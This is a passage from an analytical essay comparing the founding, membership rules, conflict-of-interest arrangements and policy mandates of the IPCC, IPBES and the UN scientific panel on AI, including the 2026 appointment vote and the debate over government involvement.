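| Nominations by states | "Due consideration" to these and to other nominations | Same | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" to these; other nominations not mentioned |
| Limits on members | None | Two per nationality; no UN employees | Two per affiliation; no UN employees | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |
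| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |

The final text limits how many panel members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and the two limits address different risks. A limit on nationality alone would have let one company place many employees on the panel, as long as they came from different countries. If the text had limited only affiliation, 20 American universities could have filled all 40 seats with two people each.

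The limit of two members per nationality also guarantees that at least 20 countries have a member. It restricts the United States and China most, since each has far more than two leading AI researchers. It has little or no effect on smaller countries with a few strong candidates.

The return of state nominations in August was a modest gain for the G77 and China. "Due consideration" requires the Secretary-General to look at a government's candidate but does not determine the decision. The Assembly also kept the fourth revision's separate assurance to developing countries that the Secretary-General would take account of candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development.

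The second revision called the Secretary-General's list "closed", presumably meaning that the Assembly could accept or reject the whole list but not replace individual names. The co-facilitators deleted the word in the third revision, but the final text gives the Assembly no procedure for changing the list.

### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations FAQ, so about one in 65 got a seat. The criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* closely follow the resolution and include expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance.

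António Guterres had ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, ODET, review the applications before he recommended the 40 experts. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, he called the review "independent", presumably meaning independent of governments. The reviewers were all UN bodies, so UN employees helped to choose a panel that governments had barred them from joining. The co-facilitators had also deleted the names of these three organisations from the clause on the panel's secretariat.

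The panel's membership is more varied than the rules required. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Most members are computer scientists, but they include a philosopher, a physicist and an expert on children's rights. The founders of IPBES removed "scientific" from the name of their expert body to make the body broader. The AI panel has the word in its name, but its members still include a journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

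Several members work outside their countries of nationality. Eight members come from African countries, but four of them are professors at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and a fifth leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Besides the two American members, one member each from Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis holds a post at an American university. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed with the same affiliation.

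The G77 and China wanted developing countries to have a larger part in the panel partly because expertise and resources are concentrated elsewhere. Counting members by nationality makes that concentration look smaller than it is, because some members work outside their home countries. These members may still know conditions at home well, and a scientist who left Senegal for Princeton is still evidence of Senegalese talent. The IPCC's quota for lead authors had a similar weakness, since it could bring in people from developing countries but could not supply the missing research.

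On 3 March 2026 the members elected Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The IPCC adopted the same arrangement for its working groups only in 1993, after governments had divided the first chairs among three large powers.

### The vote of February 2026

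The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 member states did not take part.

The US delegate complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had selected the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The delegate also invoked sovereignty and the limits of the UN's mandate, and said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

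The complaint about transparency has some basis. The UN's FAQ gives the criteria and the number of applicants, but does not disclose how the three organisations ranked candidates, who was on the shortlist, or which of the 40 had a government's support. Unsuccessful applicants, and any government that backed them, could learn little from it about why they were not chosen.

The membership list gives less support to the fear of authoritarian influence. China and the United States each have two members, and Russia has one. The Chinese and Russian members could argue for their governments' views, but they would need to persuade many colleagues from other countries on the 40-member panel. The United States had received as many seats as the rules allowed, so it had no obvious reason to complain about the number.

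The Group of 77 and China welcomed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The bloc said it had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based process, but it praised the list for the experts' broad geographical spread. Mexico defended the process more directly, crediting it with "reflection and diligence". Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, answered the American argument about sovereignty by saying that no state could build rules for AI alone.

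Mexico also regretted that the vote was on "the list as a whole". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about one member, an expert nominated by Russia. It said his links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a large state-owned bank, might be a conflict of interest. Because there was a single vote on all 40 names, Ukraine could not withhold support from him without also withholding it from the other 39.

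The case also confirms that at least one government's nominee won a seat. In IPBES, a government with similar doubts could have raised them while the regional groups were choosing candidates or during the plenary election. The Assembly received a complete list five months before the panel was due to present its first report. Rejecting the list would probably have made the panel miss that date, so governments had good reason to accept one they mostly liked.

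### Members employed by technology companies

Oweke notes that governments wanted to keep the panel independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large US ones. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta, Silvio Savarese for Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft. Oweke therefore doubts that the panel can be protected from industry, and points out that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

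The limit of two members per affiliation could not prevent this, because each of the four works for a different company. The panel also has commercial ties beyond these four. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, and Román Orús of Spain co-founded the quantum-computing and AI company Multiverse Computing. Other members have founded or run smaller firms. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory.

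The European Union chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports the enforcement of its AI Act. Its *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars experts from working for a provider of AI systems during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. That rule would almost certainly have excluded the four company employees on the UN panel.

The EU has a better reason than the UN to be strict, because EU experts may have to help regulators investigate a particular company, while the UN panel only reviews research. The panel's members also need to understand the most advanced AI systems, and much of the knowledge about these systems is inside the companies that build them. Having four company employees among the 40 members could therefore be reasonable, provided that the panel can use what they know. Confidentiality may prevent them from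 telling their colleagues what the panel most needs to know.

Excluding company employees would not have removed the industry's influence. Companies pay for much academic research on AI, and Oweke argues that this funding shifts research towards commercial applications and away from AI's effects on society. A professor with a large company grant may have as much to lose as an employee of that company, so good disclosure rules may matter more than a ban on employees.

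Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and this duty continues after appointment. The resolution does not require the disclosures to be published, and it has no rule on what happens after a member discloses a conflict. For instance, a Meta employee may have to disclose the job, but the resolution does not bar them from drafting a passage about Meta's models.

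Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel in July 2026 for issuing its first report without declarations of its members' interests. They called for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules requiring members with a conflict to step aside from part of the work. They stressed that the lack of declarations was not evidence that companies had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so at least one of the critics supported the idea.

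The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. Publishing disclosures seems more important for the AI panel than for the IPCC, which keeps them confidential, because the AI panel has no plenary of governments that could raise concerns about an author before a report comes out.

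Ties to governments have received less attention, apart from Ukraine's complaint. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The resolution excludes UN employees but not people who work for or advise a government. All 40 members serve in their personal capacity, but those with government ties may find it hard to criticise a policy they helped to write. A strict ban on such ties would also have excluded many of the most experienced experts on AI policy, who have advised a government at some point.

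### Governments' influence at each step

| Step | IPCC | IPBES | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Governments name their own representatives; governments and other organisations nominate authors | UN regional groups of governments nominate MEP members | Open call to individuals, with "due consideration" for states' nominees |
| Selection | Governments agreed on the first working group chairs; chairs settle the writing teams | The plenary elects the MEP | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after a review by ITU, ODET and UNESCO; the General Assembly appoints them |
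| Balance | From 1993, a developing-country lead author in each chapter and shared working group chairs | Equal numbers from the five UN regions | Geographical and gender balance; at most two members per nationality or affiliation |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential disclosure, reviewed by a standing committee | Left to the plenary in 2012 | Disclosure required; no rule on publication or recusal |

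Governments have the most influence over individual appointments in IPBES, where they nominate and elect the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel. In the IPCC, they have complete control over the choice of representatives, strong control over chairs and fairly weak control over authors. They have the least influence in the AI panel, where a state can nominate someone and vote on the final list, but the Secretary-General chooses who is on it.

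Governments had more influence over the AI panel's rules for a balanced membership, because they had to write those rules before anyone was appointed. The limit of two members per nationality does more to stop one country from dominating than anything in the IPCC's early rules. Governments had a strong reason to insist on this limit because they could not expect to control who was chosen. They had less reason in 1988, when each could send its own representative to the IPCC.

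The lack of a plenary also helps explain why nominations to the AI panel were so contentious in 2025. Brazil could argue for an IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel (MEP) free of national interests because governments would still make the final decisions in the plenary. By June 2025, the G77 and China had lost the plenary they wanted for the AI panel, and helping to choose its members was one of the few ways they could still influence it.

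In all three foundings, governments did less about conflicts of interest than about any other step in choosing the experts. They went further for the AI panel than for IPBES by making disclosure compulsory, but they left the panel's members to decide what to do about each other's conflicts. A committee of outsiders would be more convincing, and the members could ask for one without waiting for the General Assembly.

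All 40 terms end in February 2029. Guterres's successor will recommend the next list of experts unless the Assembly changes the procedure. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom each have a veto. These five governments have some influence over who recommends the experts, though none of them can veto an expert.

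## What each panel may say about policy

The AI panel's experts don't answer to a plenary, but the General Assembly's resolution requires their annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The IPCC and IPBES now follow much the same rule. A panel may tell governments what is happening, what will probably happen next, and what a given policy would achieve or cost, but not which policy to choose.

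The rule is based on a distinction between evidence and values. Scientists can estimate how much a policy would reduce a harm, but they have no special authority on whether the reduction is worth the money or who should pay. The rule is also meant to protect the science, because a government that dislikes a recommendation may attack the research behind it.

Three invented sentences show how the rule works:

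- **Climate:** "If emissions stay at their present level until 2050, the world will probably warm by more than 2°C."
- **Biodiversity:** "Governments should protect 40% of the world's remaining wetlands by 2040."
- **AI:** "Present safeguards on the most capable AI systems are inadequate."

The climate sentence is acceptable. It matters for policy because governments can influence emissions, but it doesn't advise them to do anything.

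The biodiversity sentence breaks the rule. A panel could give most of the same information by estimating how many species the protection would save and what it would cost. It could also write that governments would need to protect 40% of wetlands to meet a target they had already adopted. If the panel had picked the target itself, it would still be recommending a policy, though less openly.

The AI sentence is borderline because it doesn't recommend anything, but "inadequate" implies a standard. Safeguards that fail once in a thousand attempts might be good enough for a homework helper but far too weak for a system that could help someone make a pathogen. If a law sets the standard, the panel can report that the safeguards fall short of it. Otherwise, the panel is deciding how much risk is acceptable. The panel would be safer reporting how often the safeguards fail in tests and what those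 failures could lead to.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already published a similar sentence. The web page for its *Preliminary Report* gives the report's "central warning" as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". This compares two rates of change, so evidence can support or contradict it. It probably stays within the rule, because governments could respond by strengthening safeguards, slowing development or accepting the risk.

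Other passages in the report come closer to advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that gaining AI's full benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance", and that the safe use of AI in education and mental health requires "dedicated investments and policies". Few governments would reject these goals, and the proposed means are too vague to commit anyone to much. The panel would have found it much harder to defend a call for a particular tax or licence.

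The resolution applies the rule to the report and does not mention members' other statements. In the UN press release for the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. The report itself would have to avoid such a judgement about acceptable risk.

### The IPCC's first brief

The IPCC began with a much wider brief. The 1988 WMO resolution tasked it with both assessment and "formulating realistic response strategies", so governments expected it to help draw up policies as well as review the evidence on them.

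The 1987 resolution that called for an intergovernmental mechanism covered only the size, timing and possible impact of climate change. WMO and UNEP added the second task, on responses, when they drafted the panel's terms of reference in the summer of 1988.

Agrawala explains that the wider brief was a risk because scientists could say more confidently how the climate was changing than what the damage would be, and they were even less certain what possible policies would cost. A panel limited to the natural sciences would have reached firmer conclusions and perhaps had more authority. But this was the first official international assessment of the subject, and only a broad one could reveal gaps that spanned several disciplines. There was also a precedent in the Climate Impact Assessment Program, a similarly broad American assessment that N. Sundararaman, the panel's Secretary, had worked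 on in the early 1970s.

Malta then proposed adding still more. A few weeks before the IPCC's first plenary in November 1988, it introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly. The draft called on the panel to begin work at once on a review and recommendations covering five subjects:

- the science of climate change
- its social and economic impacts
- possible policy responses
- relevant treaties and other legal instruments
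- elements that a future climate convention might include

The Assembly adopted the proposal that December as resolution 43/53. It asked the heads of WMO and UNEP to make recommendations, through the IPCC, on strengthening existing legal instruments and on the contents of a possible convention. The IPCC could hardly do this without prescribing policy.

Malta's list led delegates to consider whether the IPCC needed five working groups. They settled on Tolba's three and assigned work on legal instruments and the elements of a convention to Working Group III, which dealt with response strategies and had an American chair.

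### Working Group III and the climate convention

Governments had no other body in which to discuss a climate treaty, so Working Group III gave them a place to try out ideas for one before formal talks began, without committing themselves.

In October 1989 a small task force on a climate convention met for the first time. It was supposed to turn Working Group III's ideas into measures that governments could accept. WMO and UNEP had each sent two representatives, three experts came from the working group's sub-group on legal measures, and the remaining member was the coordinator of the upcoming world climate conference.

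According to Agrawala, Tolba also hoped the task force would keep the subject out of the General Assembly, where the talks would become more political. A similar informal group of legal and technical experts had prepared the way for the ozone convention.

Brazil and Mexico distrusted this arrangement. Few developing countries were taking part in the IPCC, and Brazil and Mexico thought climate change was closely tied to development and therefore not a purely technical matter. Many other developing countries, particularly in Africa, supported the panel. Brazil and Mexico pressed for the General Assembly to take charge, and the United States eventually backed them. After government representatives met in September 1990, the Assembly created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to write the convention. The negotiations moved to the committee, and the IPCC continued to assess the science.

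Jean Ripert, who chaired the new committee, said that Working Group III's "first-cut" at the elements of a convention let the negotiators work faster than if they had started from nothing.

*Origin and Design* suggests another benefit. Working Group III may have had a "buffer function", protecting the scientific work in the other groups by giving governments somewhere to argue about policy. This is plausible but hard to prove. The summary from the group on science won more respect than the summaries on impacts and responses, but Agrawala attributes the difference to disagreement, greater uncertainty and value judgements in the latter two subjects, which would have caused trouble with or without a buffer.

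The IPCC changed the tasks of Working Groups II and III in 1992, and in 1997 Agrawala wrote that it "studiously stays clear from policy recommendations". The panel even avoided advising on research priorities, because Bolin feared that power over research money would politicise its work. Some critics thought this caution made the IPCC less useful. Its managers replied that they had no other way to keep its scientific credibility.

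The IPCC still did some work with direct uses in policy. With the OECD, it developed methods for counting national greenhouse gas emissions, and these became the accepted basis for developed countries' reports under the climate convention. The duty to report came from the convention, which governments had signed, and not from the IPCC.

### What counted as prescriptive at Busan

The founders of IPBES could draw on this experience. None of the delegations at Busan in June 2010 appears to have wanted a platform that prescribed policy, but they disagreed about how firmly to forbid such prescription and what the ban should cover.

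Brazil, supported by China and Antigua and Barbuda, proposed that IPBES "must not" be policy-prescriptive, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Colombia accepted "must", but the United States and the European Union insisted on "should". The Bulletin lists the agreed principles under "should", so that wording was apparently adopted. The Busan text was not a treaty, so the choice had little legal effect, but "must not" would have given governments in later plenaries stronger grounds to object to sentences they disliked.

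The dispute over "emerging" issues was more serious, because a panel might prescribe policy just by choosing its subjects. If scientists noticed that a new pesticide was killing wild bees, and assessed it without any government having asked, the assessment would put pressure on governments to restrict the pesticide even if it recommended nothing. Brazil and its allies considered the choice of emerging issues policy-prescriptive and wanted to leave it to the plenary.

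Delegates returned to the question on the last day. Iran warned of political subjectivity, and China thought the platform might need a new set of rules for identifying such issues, like those under the Convention on Biological Diversity. ICSU and two other scientific organisations answered that policymakers had to be able to act before damage to nature became irreversible.

The final argument was over three ways of describing new topics:

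| Proposed by | Wording | Who could start an assessment of the pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | "identified through science at appropriate scales and referred to the plenary" | Scientists could raise it, and the plenary would receive their proposal |
| Brazil | "as requested by governments and MEAs approved by the plenary" (MEAs are environmental treaties) | A government or treaty body would have to ask first |
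| Colombia | "identified by science and as decided upon by the plenary" | Scientists could raise it, but the plenary would decide |

More delegations supported New Zealand, including the European Union, the United States, Russia, Ghana and Cameroon. Iran and Argentina supported Brazil. Delegates accepted a version from Colombia, which said it would remove the fear of "politics prejudging science". This version did not use Brazil's wording, but the plenary could still reject a subject, so Brazil kept much of the control it wanted.

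Governments also disagreed about who else could ask IPBES for an assessment. Mexico, South Africa, Norway and Japan were among those willing to accept requests from environmental treaty bodies and from outside groups such as scientific organisations, charities and companies. Brazil warned that this would be expensive. It preferred governments to send their requests through the Convention on Biological Diversity alone, or through the six conventions related to biodiversity. China wanted to start with just the Convention on Biological Diversity and perhaps widen the list later.

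The agreed text gave priority to requests from governments, which could submit them directly or through the treaties' governing bodies, and the plenary would rank them. Other groups could offer suggestions, which the platform would take into account "where appropriate". The United States and the European Union tried to delete those two words because they might discourage scientists and other outsiders from contributing. Iran, Russia and the African Group answered that delegates had already agreed on them.

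#### Policy tools and capacity-building

IPBES also received two functions that go beyond assessment. The first was to support policy by identifying useful tools and methods, such as a way to estimate how much flood damage a wetland prevents. Israel, China and Iran objected to having the platform develop such tools itself, calling this policy-prescriptive. Their concern was reasonable, because a method that puts a high value on wetlands makes a plan to drain one look worse.

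But many developing countries needed the tools. The African Group wanted countries to become better at developing their own, and Brazil wanted IPBES to promote new ones. Under the compromise, IPBES identifies tools and helps decision-makers access them. It promotes their further development only "where necessary", a qualifier Iran proposed.

The second function was capacity-building, which meant helping countries produce and use the science. A government with few biodiversity experts cannot contribute much to an assessment or easily apply its results. China stressed this lack of capacity at Busan, while Gabon and Ethiopia hoped the platform would narrow the scientific gap with developed countries. UNEP's head, Achim Steiner, named support for developing countries as one of the platform's two key roles.

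Delegates mostly argued about money. The European Union wanted IPBES to "call for" support rather than "provide" it, so that nobody would mistake the platform for a fund. The agreed text includes both verbs but limits the support to the highest-priority needs directly related to the platform's activities. IPBES would also bring potential funders together.

Governments barred IPBES from doing new research but let it encourage research by others. Under wording that China proposed, it would "catalyze" new knowledge through discussions with scientific organisations, policymakers and funders. Bolin had kept the IPCC from influencing research in this way.

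### How the AI panel's task narrowed

The AI panel's task narrowed between February and July 2025. The UN co-facilitators' elements paper of 28 February included horizon scanning (a systematic search for developments that may matter in future) and early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The panel would also have assessed AI's capabilities and started "targeted research on capacity-building gaps".

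| Text | What the panel would assess or do | New limits |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; horizon scanning, early warnings and research on capacity gaps | None |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts; identify capacity gaps and "model biases" | Horizon scanning and early warnings dropped |
| First revision, 15 May | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Existing research only; the annual report is to be "policy-relevant" |
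| Second revision, 4 June | Same | "Non-prescriptive" added; the preamble describes the Global Digital Compact as non-military |
| Third revision, 24 June | Same | The resolution itself covers only non-military AI |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same | The activities of the panel and the Dialogue are also limited to non-military AI |

The General Assembly kept all these limits in August. The drafts do not show which delegations asked for each one, so the evidence on that is mostly indirect.

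In its response to the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research. It wanted the panel to distil existing knowledge and avoid duplicating work by bodies such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes. It also asked what "model biases" meant. The first revision limited the panel to existing research and, according to CADE's summary, no longer mentions model biases. This matches what the ICC wanted, but the co-facilitators may have had other reasons. The IPCC and IPBES do no new research either.

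Deleting "capabilities" partly restored the original mandate. The Global Digital Compact had called for assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, and the co-facilitators had added capabilities. The deletion made little difference in practice, because assessing an AI system's risks requires knowing what it can do. The panel describes its preliminary report as an assessment of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.

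The deletions removed a duty to scan the horizon and give early warnings, but the panel still does both. In its report, it projected that AI agents would soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks, if the current rate of improvement continued. It also warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management might lead to catastrophic outcomes. The panel plans thematic briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues", the kind of subject that divided governments at Busan.

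The word "non-prescriptive" first appeared in the second revision, and CADE described it as a clarification. The same draft removed the Plenary on AI. The two changes may be connected, because governments that were losing a permanent channel to the experts had more reason to limit what the experts could write. According to the United Nations press report, the G77 and China stressed sovereignty among other principles at the adoption. The United States later objected to the panel partly on grounds of sovereignty too. A ban on prescriptive advice would have appealed to all of them.

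The non-military limit also comes from the Compact, which dealt only with non-military matters, but the wording became stricter over three drafts. The second revision only described the Compact's scope. In the third, the co-facilitators made the limit on the resolution explicit, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted. The fourth applied the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

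Global Partners Digital (2025) had already objected to the milder wording in June because it might exclude dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, the same image-recognition software might help a farmer find diseased crops and an army find targets. The resolution has no rule for such systems, but the most natural reading is that the panel may assess the farmer's use and not the army's. This is probably the most important gap in the panel's mandate, since governments that want an overall view of AI's effects on security will have to look elsewhere for the military part.

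### What the Global Dialogue does instead

The Assembly left the discussion of policy to the Global Dialogue, where governments and other participants consider what to do about the panel's findings. The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy AI systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and ways to make countries' approaches to governance compatible. *AI explained* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

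At the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, participants discussed the panel's findings in four thematic clusters, according to ITU.

The panel and the Dialogue can still cover the same subject. One of the seven areas in the panel's preliminary report is management, governance and reliability. The panel found that dozens of AI governance instruments were already in use, but that they were fragmented and their real-world effects were rarely measured. This finding is non-prescriptive because it describes existing policies. Whether to replace those instruments is a question for the Dialogue.

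The UN's publicity makes this division harder to see. At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). As a political official, he is free to urge action, but the press release printed his appeal to act "without delay" beside the panel's findings, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the panel's advice.

Capacity-building also ended up mostly outside the AI panel, whereas it is one of IPBES's own functions. The AI resolution encourages UN agencies to provide it and to take the work of the panel and the Dialogue into account. The co-facilitators added this paragraph in the third revision. The G77 and China named robust capacity-building as a core priority when the resolution was adopted, so the addition probably answered one of their demands.

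#### Paragraph 8

Governments argued longest about what should follow from the Dialogues. Under the first revision, the co-chairs of each New York Dialogue would have consulted on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. The United Nations text of the second revision reduced this to a "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. In the third and fourth revisions, paragraph 8 again provided for a separate text:

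| | Third revision | Fourth revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who would lead | Two new co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country | The co-facilitators of the Compact's review |
| Process | "Consultations" | "Intergovernmental negotiations" |
| Result | A General Assembly resolution, adopted before the review | A declaration of common understandings, as an input to the review |
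| Who could support it | Member states, by adopting it | Governments, with endorsement open to "all relevant stakeholders" |

CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) calls this the main substantive change in that draft. A declaration that fed into a review would have had less formal standing than a General Assembly resolution. But the draft now required governments to negotiate, a firmer commitment than consulting.

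In August the Assembly dropped the declaration and went back to consultations led by the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. In April, ICC had supported non-binding outcomes because it wanted participants to exchange experience rather than argue over wording.

The panel has no formal part in these consultations. Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs are to take account of the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but the paragraph doesn't mention the panel's reports. The findings can still reach the talks through those summaries or through delegates who have read the reports. In 1989, by contrast, experts from the IPCC's working group sat on the task force preparing a convention.

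### Who sets the questions

A panel that may not recommend policies can still influence them through the questions it answers. In the IPCC, governments set the agenda in the plenary, and the working groups turn it into detailed outlines. After 1990 the treaty negotiators also had questions, and they did not always get answers in time. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who chaired the negotiating committee after Ripert, complained in 1994 that the IPCC had its own programme of work and would not deliver "by client's request". He accused it of a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome", because it had encouraged the idea of a convention but could not keep up with the convention's demands.

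The IPCC had already begun to respond. Bolin had written to the committee's chair in March 1993, and senior officials from the two bodies started meeting that November. The panel wrote a special report for the convention's first conference in 1995. It later also produced short technical papers, which took about six months because they drew on assessments that governments had already approved.

In IPBES, the questions mostly come from governments, and the plenary chooses among them. Colombia's wording lets scientists suggest others.

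The AI panel largely chooses its own subjects, within limits set by governments. The zero draft would have given its expert committee explicit power to "define research areas". The resolution has no such clause, but it lets the panel issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". In its first report, the panel chose to concentrate on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks rather than try to cover them all.

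Under the early drafts, suggestions from the Global Dialogue would also have reached the panel, but the co-facilitators dropped this provision in the second revision. Governments can still propose subjects in the General Assembly's dialogues with the co-chairs, though the panel doesn't have to take them up. At Busan, Brazil treated choosing a new topic as a policy decision. By that standard, the AI panel has more power over policy than the word "non-prescriptive" suggests.

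## What gives a scientific panel authority with governments

The AI panel largely chooses which questions to answer, but this freedom gives it influence only if governments accept its answers. A scientific panel has authority with governments when they treat its findings as settled and argue only about what to do next. In the UN climate talks, for example, delegates can debate who should cut emissions without first debating whether emissions warm the planet. Each government decides whom to believe, so a panel may have authority with some governments and none with others.

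A scientific panel needs more than good science to earn authority with governments. The AGGG's scientists were eminent but had little influence on governments. According to Sheila Jasanoff's *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, decades of research on scientific controversies show that a claim's credibility depends at least as much on the people and institutions who speak for it as on how far scientists agree.

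Publicity is not enough to give a panel authority with governments either. News outlets, including IPS in *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), covered the release of the AI panel's preliminary report in July 2026, which shows that journalists thought the report mattered. A better sign of authority would be two governments with opposing policies relying on the same finding.

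### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The best-known explanation of why governments use some scientific advice and ignore the rest comes from David Cash and colleagues, who published it in 2003. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies their ideas to warnings about eruptions. They concluded that scientific information is most useful to decision-makers when it meets three criteria:

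- **Credibility:** the evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound.
- **Legitimacy:** the people affected see the process as fair and unbiased.
- **Salience:** the findings bear on a decision that somebody has to make.

Suppose the AI panel reported that chatbots help pupils learn algebra. The finding would be credible if it came from well-run trials. African governments might still doubt its legitimacy if all the trials had taken place in Europe and no African expert had helped interpret them. The finding would be salient to an education minister deciding whether to buy the software, but probably not to a defence minister.

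Meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet. Line-by-line approval gives every government a say but makes readers suspect political editing. Two rounds of outside review make a report more reliable but may delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform. Excluding company employees from a panel may make it look fairer but also reduce its expertise.

The framework does not specify which criterion should take priority when they conflict. The political scientist Peter Haas points out in *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics* (2018) that there has been very little research on what governments look for in scientific advice. Panels cannot force anyone to listen, so their authority depends on governments choosing to defer to them, which governments may do for different reasons.

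Governments can also stop deferring to a panel. Critics found errors about melting glaciers in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, and the panel was slow to respond. In 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review the panel. According to Haas, the council also criticised the panel's opaque management and the different ways its working groups described uncertainty. The IPCC lost trust even though governments had approved the assessment's summaries.

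### The argument for involving governments

Two arguments about the AI panel's prospects give opposite answers. The first predicts that the panel will have little authority:

1. Governments treat findings as settled when their own officials helped to produce them.
2. The AI panel gives governments very little part in producing its findings.
3. Governments will therefore probably not treat its findings as settled.

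The warning that a panel without governments risks irrelevance was common in 2025, but it predates the negotiations. It goes back at least to *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*, an essay by Hadrien Pouget, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The essay was in circulation by December 2024, and a forum post sharing it quotes its thesis that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance".

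In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper that came out of a July 2024 workshop, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that scientists and policymakers should write the UN's report together, much as they do in the IPCC. They thought the process of reaching agreement was valuable in itself, because the officials involved would go on to take part in other international talks and make policy at home.

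The most direct evidence for the first premise comes from Jean Ripert, who chaired the climate convention negotiations. According to Agrawala, Ripert said that because the IPCC was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about climate change and become more willing to negotiate. He considered this key to the signing of the convention in 1992.

Ripert had watched the same governments in both bodies, and so was in a good position to judge. But Ripert had also led an IPCC committee and may have been inclined to think well of the panel. The testimony is also about education, which governments can get in other ways. An official might learn as much from a week of briefings as from a week of arguing over a summary, though arguing would give them more reason to pay attention.

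In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) similarly concluded that those who must act on an assessment need to take part in making it. They were advising on a new panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of germs to survive the drugs meant to kill them. They held interviews and roundtables with 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and also drew on Hughes's research on the IPCC since 2008. This evidence gives a detailed picture of one institution but cannot show that panels organised differently do worse, and people who have spent years in or around the IPCC may overrate its methods.

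The conclusion also does not follow, because even if governments accept findings that they helped to produce, they may accept others too. Pouget and colleagues themselves mention the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it in its own work, although other governments had not negotiated its text.

Government participation also has drawbacks. Agrawala found that many people regarded the IPCC's summaries as political bargains, which sometimes damaged the summaries' credibility. Governments can also block wording that they do not want to hear later. According to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, China proposed replacing "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with narrower wording in the IPCC, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete the phrase. The sixth assessment's summary on cutting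 emissions uses "phase-out" only once, in reference to heavily polluting facilities. Late in 2023, the president of that year's UN climate conference said there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. A summary that governments have approved may have great authority on what it covers but leave them free to dispute what it omits.

### The argument for independence

The second argument starts from the problem of trust:

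1. Most officials cannot check the science themselves, so they rely on experts they believe to be impartial.
2. They are less likely to believe this if governments choose, pay or edit the experts.
3. A panel will therefore have more influence the more independent it is of governments.

Peter Haas's 2002 paper *Science Policy For Multilateral Environmental Governance* reviewed research on international environmental agreements and concluded that science has more potential influence when it is more autonomous from policy. Haas and Casey Stevens developed this view in a chapter on organised science and usable knowledge in *Governing the Air*, a 2011 book on air pollution policy.

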